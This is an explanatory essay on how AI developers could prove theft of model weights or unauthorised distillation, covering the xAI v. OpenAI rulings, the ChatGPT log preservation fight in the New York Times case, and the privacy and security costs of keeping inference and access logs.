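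Other questions in the note are what records the system keeps and whether someone else can reproduce the result. To make the result reproducible, a developer would have to save the version of the classifier, its threshold and the data it examined. If the developer deleted the prompts after 30 days, an expert for the defendant couldn't run the classifier again to check a saved label such as "distillation: 0.97".

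Anthropic's reported false-positive rate would carry more weight if outsiders had measured it. Developers have good reason to keep their detection methods secret, but a defendant can't challenge a method it isn't allowed to examine. A judge might resolve this by letting only the defendant's outside experts see the method.

Even a reliable verdict would leave open who controlled the accounts and whether they trained a model on the answers.

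### What happened in xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025, about four weeks after suing its former engineer Xuechen Li. It accused OpenAI of luring away eight employees to get its trade secrets, which OpenAI (2025) called a meritless theory. OpenAI was the only defendant, so xAI had to connect the company itself to whatever the employees had done.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out her provisional reasoning in *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (30 January 2026). The table combines that reasoning with the account of her February ruling in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

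| Former employees | What xAI alleged | Why it did not implicate OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded the source code to a personal account while OpenAI was recruiting him | No sign that OpenAI encouraged it, and he never worked there |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code to a personal device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, and took a video of Elon Musk discussing company plans | No facts showing that he used either at OpenAI |
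| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when asked to certify the return of documents | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
| Two employees | Kept work chats and shared information from them with an unnamed third party | No facts showing that the information was a trade secret or that they shared it for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
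| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | No specific wrongdoing alleged |

OpenAI had asked Lin to dismiss the case before either side had to hand over evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly support the claim. Lin therefore did not decide whether Li or Fraiture stole anything, or whether OpenAI used it.

She dismissed the suit on 24 February but gave xAI until 17 March to amend it. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026), she wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", and accepted for the purposes of the ruling that they had transferred source code to their personal devices. But she found "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so".

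xAI's evidence of encouragement was largely about timing. Both men had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they copied the files. At about the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter replied "nw!" to something he had said, but xAI didn't know what. A log can date a download to the second, but it couldn't supply the missing message.

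In its February order, the court also found no facts suggesting that OpenAI knew Li had disclosed trade secrets in an interview presentation, or that any of the former employees had used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI. Li never started there, because OpenAI withdrew its offer after xAI got a restraining order against him. Tishler (2026) points out in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the restraining order helped protect xAI's secrets but also made it harder to argue that OpenAI had used them.

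Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, notes that some states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use the company's secrets. California rejects this argument. In her January notice, Lin worried that inferring use from Fraiture's copying would expose a company to liability whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from an earlier job.

xAI's lawyers argued that they couldn't find evidence of encouragement until discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Lin rejected this argument. In March she also refused to pause the case for six months, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

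xAI's next complaint concentrated on Li's interview presentation. It said OpenAI had asked him to present the technical side of a past project, knowing that he worked on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she held that asking candidates about previous work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to asking for trade secrets.

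To show that the interviewers knew the information was a trade secret, xAI pointed to Li's slides, which it said described training recipes, checkpoints and training problems and were labelled "confidential material" on the first page. But xAI did not file the slides, and Lin found it unclear how detailed they were or whether the interviewers had seen them. Even if the interviewers had seen the label, they could have thought it referred to Li's agreement to keep the recruitment confidential, or they might have thought the information was sensitive without realising that it was a trade secret.

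Lin contrasted this with a 2019 case in which the cover of a technical report bore the name Genentech and the words "Confidential" and "Internal Only". The recipient also allegedly had instructions not to show it to anyone else. An AI developer that puts its name on every page of its documents can make it much harder for a rival to say that it didn't know whose they were.

In the other case, Li had refused to answer questions about whether he shared secrets with OpenAI, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Lin held that even if his silence implied that he had shared them, it wouldn't show what OpenAI knew.

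On whether OpenAI used the secrets, the June order found that xAI had alleged at most that OpenAI passively received them. Under Lin's reading of the law, acquiring a secret requires active conduct, so merely listening to Li's presentation would not be enough, even if OpenAI had known what it was hearing. Possessing a secret isn't enough either.

This reasoning protects employers from lawsuits over ordinary interviews, but it makes it harder for owners to sue, because the best evidence of use may be on the rival's servers, which the owner can't inspect until it has persuaded a judge that use is plausible. xAI could still have strengthened its complaint by filing the slides, but even detailed internal records of a theft would not have solved its main problem, which was showing that the rival used what was taken.

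### Proving use inside a trained model

In older cases, owners could often find evidence of use in the defendant's product. Mondaq describes a case in which Autodesk alleged that a competitor's software had the same peculiar bugs as its own. In another, a former executive of the self-driving car company WeRide founded a rival that demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after he left. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, where WeRide's code needed it. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

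A language model may contain no such clue. If a new employee mentions that two of three training methods failed at xAI, colleagues can skip those two and save months of work, and the finished weights won't show why they chose the third. A sudden improvement in a model is also weaker evidence than WeRide's ten weeks, because it could come from more computing power or a published idea.

A trade-secret case usually depends on what people put into the model, and the rival's own development records might show that in discovery. Mondaq argues that proof is especially difficult because even developers don't fully understand how their models work, but the part they don't fully understand is how weights produce an answer.

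| What someone took | Rival's records to examine | Possible sign of use | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Repository, with its history of changes | A large block of matching code appears soon after the employee arrives | Both companies used the same open-source code |
| Training recipe | Run settings and experiment logs | The same unusual settings appear without earlier trials | Someone published them |
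| Dataset | Data manifest, a list of the files used in each run | Matching hashes | Both companies bought the data from one supplier |
| Checkpoint | Starting weights of each training run | Weights with no earlier training history at the company | The company downloaded a public model |

A neutral expert could make these comparisons without showing either company the other's code. To find exact copies, the expert would search for hashes supplied by the owner. Edited code would not match those hashes, so the expert would have to compare the text of the code.

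The same kind of record could be the rival's best defence. If the rival's experiment log shows that it tried the disputed training recipe three months before the employee arrived, that is good evidence of independent discovery. This depends on the log's dates being reliable, so a developer has reason to keep tamper-evident records of its own experiments even if nobody ever steals from it.

Even a complete set of development records can fail to show that someone used confidential information. An employee can remember a number and say it in a meeting, and a colleague can then type it into a settings file. The log will name the colleague, so a court may need messages or testimony to learn where the number came from.

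### Is unauthorised distillation unlawful?

Distillation raises different problems because the developer willingly sends the model's answers to its customers. The developer could sue under copyright, contract or trade-secret law, but each claim has a serious weakness.

Copyright looks like a developer's weakest claim to its model's outputs. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that material generated entirely by AI, without enough human control over its expression, doesn't qualify for copyright. Major developers' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs, so a developer would struggle to sue for copyright infringement if someone copied them.

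A contract claim is more direct, because leading developers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. A log can show that an account accepted a given version of the terms on a given date and then sent 50,000 requests. But the developer must still identify the company behind the account, and a company that bought the transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted the terms.

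A defendant could also argue that copyright law overrides such a contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco rejected X's contract claims over the scraping of public posts, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. A developer would reply that it is enforcing a promise about how customers use a paid service. That reply is strongest against a customer that knowingly accepted the terms and weakest against outsiders who found the answers online.

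A trade-secret claim depends partly on whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, which the statute permits. A distiller can argue that it studied a product by using it, just as a manufacturer might take apart a rival's engine. The developer can answer that opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation, which the statute lists among improper means. The developer's position on acquisition would be better than xAI's, because a distiller actively collects the model's answers. In the EU, the directive allows testing of a lawfully obtained product only if the tester has no valid duty to refrain, so contract terms that forbid distillation could matter there too.

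An older scraping case, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), helps the developer. A federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large part of a database of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up individual quotes. The bot in that case had copied pieces of the secret, which was the database. A model's answers are not pieces of its weights, so an AI developer would have to explain which secret the distiller obtained. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate than ordinary answers, because the developer tries to keep it from every customer.

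## What do the records cost, and whom do they expose?

To prove that a rival distilled its model, a developer needs records of the requests and answers. Nearly all of these records involve people who have nothing to do with the dispute, and some contain source code, medical questions or passwords. Storing this text is fairly cheap, but the developer may have to hand it over to a court, or someone may steal it.

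### How much is there to store?

If a developer answers a billion requests a day, and each request and its answer together take up 4 kilobytes (about 650 words), the log grows by 4 terabytes a day, or about 1,500 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of text costs about $29,000 a month. Coding agents could raise this cost a great deal, because they may send large parts of a program with each request. At 400 kilobytes per request and answer, storing a year of text would cost about $2.9 million a month.

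Searching the log can be harder than storing it. A system that reads 10 gigabytes a second needs about 41 hours to read a year of the smaller log. Companies also compress old entries to save space. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it compresses ChatGPT conversations before moving them offline, after which only a little metadata, such as the date of each conversation, is searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions a particular phrase.

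The developer can also keep less than the full text. For each request and its answer, the table uses assumed sizes of 64 bytes for the two hashes and 200 bytes for the metadata.

| What the developer keeps | Size after a year | What an investigator can do | What an investigator can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.5 petabytes | Search for a repeated prompt, or run a new detector on old requests | Tell who was at the keyboard |
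| Hashes | 23 terabytes | Confirm that a customer sent an exact text | Read a request or find similar ones |
| Metadata | 73 terabytes | Link accounts by payment, IP address and timing | Find out what anyone asked |

Keeping the text for 30 days and the hashes and metadata for a year would take less than a sixth of the space. But if the developer discovered a 60-day distillation campaign on the campaign's last day, it could read only the prompts from the last 30 days.

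Records of file transfers are much smaller. At 500 bytes each, the 6 million transfer events that Google's software recorded every day would fill about 1.1 terabytes a year. A developer that deletes its file-access log after 30 days, as it does its customers' chats, saves almost no storage by doing so and may lose the only evidence that a checkpoint was stolen.

### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

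The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI products. Other news organisations and authors sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. One question is how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' work in its answers. The evidence is in OpenAI's logs, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

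On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she noted that the company had not indicated whether it had taken steps to preserve the data, or whether it could. Three days later, she refused to change the order. Slashdot's *NYT To Start Searching Deleted ChatGPT Logs After Beating OpenAI In Court*, quoting an Ars Technica report, says that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in June.

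The order covered deleted chats from the free version and most paid versions of ChatGPT, and most API traffic. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or API customers whose text OpenAI never stored, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The Decoder reports that some companies saw the order as a potential breach of contract by OpenAI, because their confidential data would stay on its servers for longer. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it was still holding some chats from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open.

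Meanwhile, the two sides were arguing over a sample of older conversations. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In October 2025 the news organisations demanded the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

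OpenAI objected that removing names and contact details doesn't make a conversation private. A user's trading strategy or unpublished source code may identify nobody and still be confidential. OpenAI also cited a 2006 case in which AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

OpenAI also objected that the court had overlooked a less intrusive method. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed finding these with search terms and by matching runs of consecutive words. For the rest, it would provide labels from a classifier showing what people used ChatGPT for, but no text.

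On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that even conversations without copied text were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Those conversations could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but thought three safeguards protected it well enough: the much smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the material. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped calls, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

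By then OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample with about 19 billion redactions. The judge counted 15.4 million logs, which works out to more than 1,200 redactions per conversation. Wang called this version "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted one on 22 January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

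In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after the preservation order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the ones they chose. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying.

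An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. It had not ruled on fair use either by 2 November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of works at issue at 10.8 million.

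Any developer that logs requests to catch distillers could face the same demands. A court can order it to produce the text for an unrelated case, regardless of why the developer kept it. And if the developer has said publicly that it found one prompt template across thousands of accounts, it will struggle to persuade a judge that it can't search its logs for a newspaper article.

### What European law allows and requires

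The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Protecting a model from theft can be such a purpose. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, but the developer has to justify how much it keeps and for how long. A year may be easy to justify for a list of which accounts downloaded a checkpoint, but much harder for the full text of every customer's conversations.

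Customers can also ask for a copy of their data or for its deletion. The developer may refuse to delete what it needs for a legal claim, so it could keep the records of a suspected distiller during a lawsuit. That exception wouldn't justify keeping all other customers' chats in case one of those customers turns out to be a distiller.

The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but for safety rather than to protect model weights or intellectual property. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A recruitment system might log, for example, which model version rejected an applicant. The records should help people recognise when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. Companies must generally keep them for at least six months.

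A developer could comply with Article 12 and still have no record of who copied its weights. Article 55 is more relevant to theft because it requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't list the events a developer has to log.

### Customers who leave no text behind

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may refuse to use a model on any other terms. The preservation order in the Times case didn't affect these customers, because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

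The developer still needs to know how many tokens each account sent so that it can bill for them. It may notice heavy use, or accounts that take turns, but it can't compare their prompts afterward. A distiller with a zero-retention contract would therefore leave much less evidence. Inference verification has the same gap, because a verifier can't recompute an answer that nobody stored. A developer with many zero-retention customers therefore can't use later checks to rule out that some answers sent to them carried hidden pieces of the weights.

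Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To defend against misuse and cyberattacks, it required 30 days of retention for all traffic to these models, including traffic through other companies' clouds. In the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the user pseudosavant quoted Anthropic's statement that it would not use the data for training or anything else unrelated to safety. They also pointed out that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that a coding agent's traffic could include a customer's entire codebase.

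Business customers objected, and OpenAI took the opposite approach. In August it began testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across related requests while keeping zero retention. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic gave way and dropped the data retention requirement for its next models (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due in the autumn, which would store the data in a cloud that the customer entirely controls (Constellation Research, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). For everyone else, Anthropic lists a default retention period of at least 30 days for its most capable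 models.

Both systems might catch an outsider who has hijacked a customer's account, since that customer wants to help. They look weaker when the customer is the distiller. If the log is in the distiller's own cloud, Anthropic needs some way to stop the distiller from deleting it. A root hash would reveal the deletion but not restore the prompts. OpenAI's system would give an investigator a warning signal, but both the investigator and a wrongly accused customer might lack the text needed to check it.

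### When the records help the other side

The inventory that helps a developer trace stolen training data can also show that the developer took someone else's data. Authors sued Anthropic and Meta over books the companies had downloaded from pirate libraries, and in both cases the companies' own records of the downloads became evidence.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. His order gave the dates and sizes of three sets of downloads, which totaled more than seven million copies. The next month he let authors sue as a group over two of the sets, LibGen and PiLiMi, whose catalogues made it possible to identify the books and their owners. He excluded the third, Books3, partly because its contents were harder to identify. Good records thus made the claim easier to bring. Anthropic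 later settled for $1.5 billion. Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, and the claim still heading for trial concerned the pirated copies, though AsiaOne describes the settlement as payment for training on pirated works.

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on its use of books to train AI. Citing internal documents, he described how Meta had failed to license books, raised the matter with Mark Zuckerberg, and then decided to use copies from LibGen. He left open a claim that Meta had also distributed books while downloading them by torrent. The kind of network records that can reveal stolen weights leaving a company could also show how much of each book Meta sent out.

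The news organisations have used internal records in a similar way. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* reports that in September 2026 they cited Microsoft's own traffic data. According to their motion, readers clicked through to the Times' websites 87% to 93% less often from Bing Chat than from ordinary Bing searches.

Deleting records of training data is risky once a company expects a lawsuit, even if it would prefer to keep fewer of them. In their motion, the news organisations mention that the authors suing OpenAI planned a separate motion over its alleged destruction of data related to books. A developer without such records would also find it hard to prove that it had bought a disputed dataset legally.

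### What employees give up

Monitoring software used to detect theft, like Google's, also records everyone else. Combined with badge times and login locations, these records can show when someone arrives late, whom they work with and perhaps that they are looking for another job.

The law limits employee monitoring to some extent. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read private messages he sent from a work account. The court asked whether the employer had warned him, how far the monitoring went, and whether less intrusive measures would have been enough. New York State requires private employers that monitor electronic communications to notify new employees in writing, but doesn't require them to minimize the monitoring.

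Audit records put whistleblowers at more risk than most employees. If a journalist obtains an internal safety report, the access log may show that only four people opened it that week. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious safety risks, but an employee who expects the company to check the log may stay silent anyway. A developer could require an outside lawyer's approval before anyone searches the log for a journalist's source. Waiting for that approval would slow the investigation if the source had also taken weights.

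A lawsuit can extend the search beyond the company's own systems. In July 2026, Apple accused OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain trade secrets. In October, a judge gave Apple access to private messages on the app LINE between people named in the case, including two OpenAI employees, according to Cadena 3's *Un juez ordena a OpenAI entregar documentos de contratación*. The judge rejected several of Apple's broader requests, such as one for information about what its former employees had created at OpenAI.

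### Why a thief might want the log

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Customers often paste credentials into prompts by mistake, and programs sometimes log their own, so someone who steals a log may gain access to other systems.

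A full inference log is also a ready-made dataset for distillation. One day of the invented developer's log contains a billion exchanges, more than six times as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's whole campaign. Someone who stole the log would need no fake accounts, and if it included the model's hidden reasoning, it would be worth more than anything the API returns. Developers should guard the log almost as closely as the weights, with an egress cap and a separate record of who reads it.

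Access logs are less useful for training a model, but a thief can use them to learn where each checkpoint is, which accounts can open it and who approves requests. A developer can remove credentials before writing an entry. If it stores a keyed hash in place of each credential, an investigator can still tell when two requests used the same credential.

### What each remedy takes away

Short retention protects users best, because nobody can steal or demand text that no longer exists. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". But a developer often learns of a theft late, as Google did with Ding, and may have already deleted the entries it needs. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping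 weight-access records for years but chats for only weeks.

If the developer encrypts each customer's log with a separate key, a thief who gets one key can read only one customer's text. Destroying the key also makes every backup of that text unreadable. But separate keys make it harder for an investigator to compare accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts, so comparing them all would require about 24,000 keys, and the investigator would have to know which accounts to ask for. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that even OpenAI can't read them. Its investigators would then have to rely on automated checks and metadata.

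Restricted queries let an investigator get counts from the records without showing anyone the text. An investigator might ask, for example, how many accounts sent a given template more than 100 times. This is close to what OpenAI offered the news organisations. It works for questions thought of in advance, but people often notice a new kind of campaign by reading the prompts. The system also has to block very narrow questions, since "how many people at this address asked about cancer?" may reveal one person's illness. If it hides any group smaller than 20 accounts, it also hides a distiller with 15 accounts.

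Pseudonyms replace account names with codes. If each account keeps the same code, an investigator can follow its behaviour without knowing whose it is, and ask for the name only when there is good evidence. If the codes change every month, a three-month campaign looks like three unrelated ones. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports the plaintiffs' complaint that OpenAI made the logs harder to search by replacing conversation identifiers with hashes and redacting the names of news outlets. Replacing account names with codes also leaves names inside the conversations visible.

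Under independent custody, an outside organisation holds the log, or at least the keys to it, so an administrator at the developer can't delete an awkward entry and a manager can't browse employees' records out of curiosity. But an investigator may have to wait hours for permission while a terabyte of weights is leaving the network, so the developer still needs its own copy of the last few days. The custodian is also another target for thieves, and a court can order it to hand over the log, just as it can order the developer.
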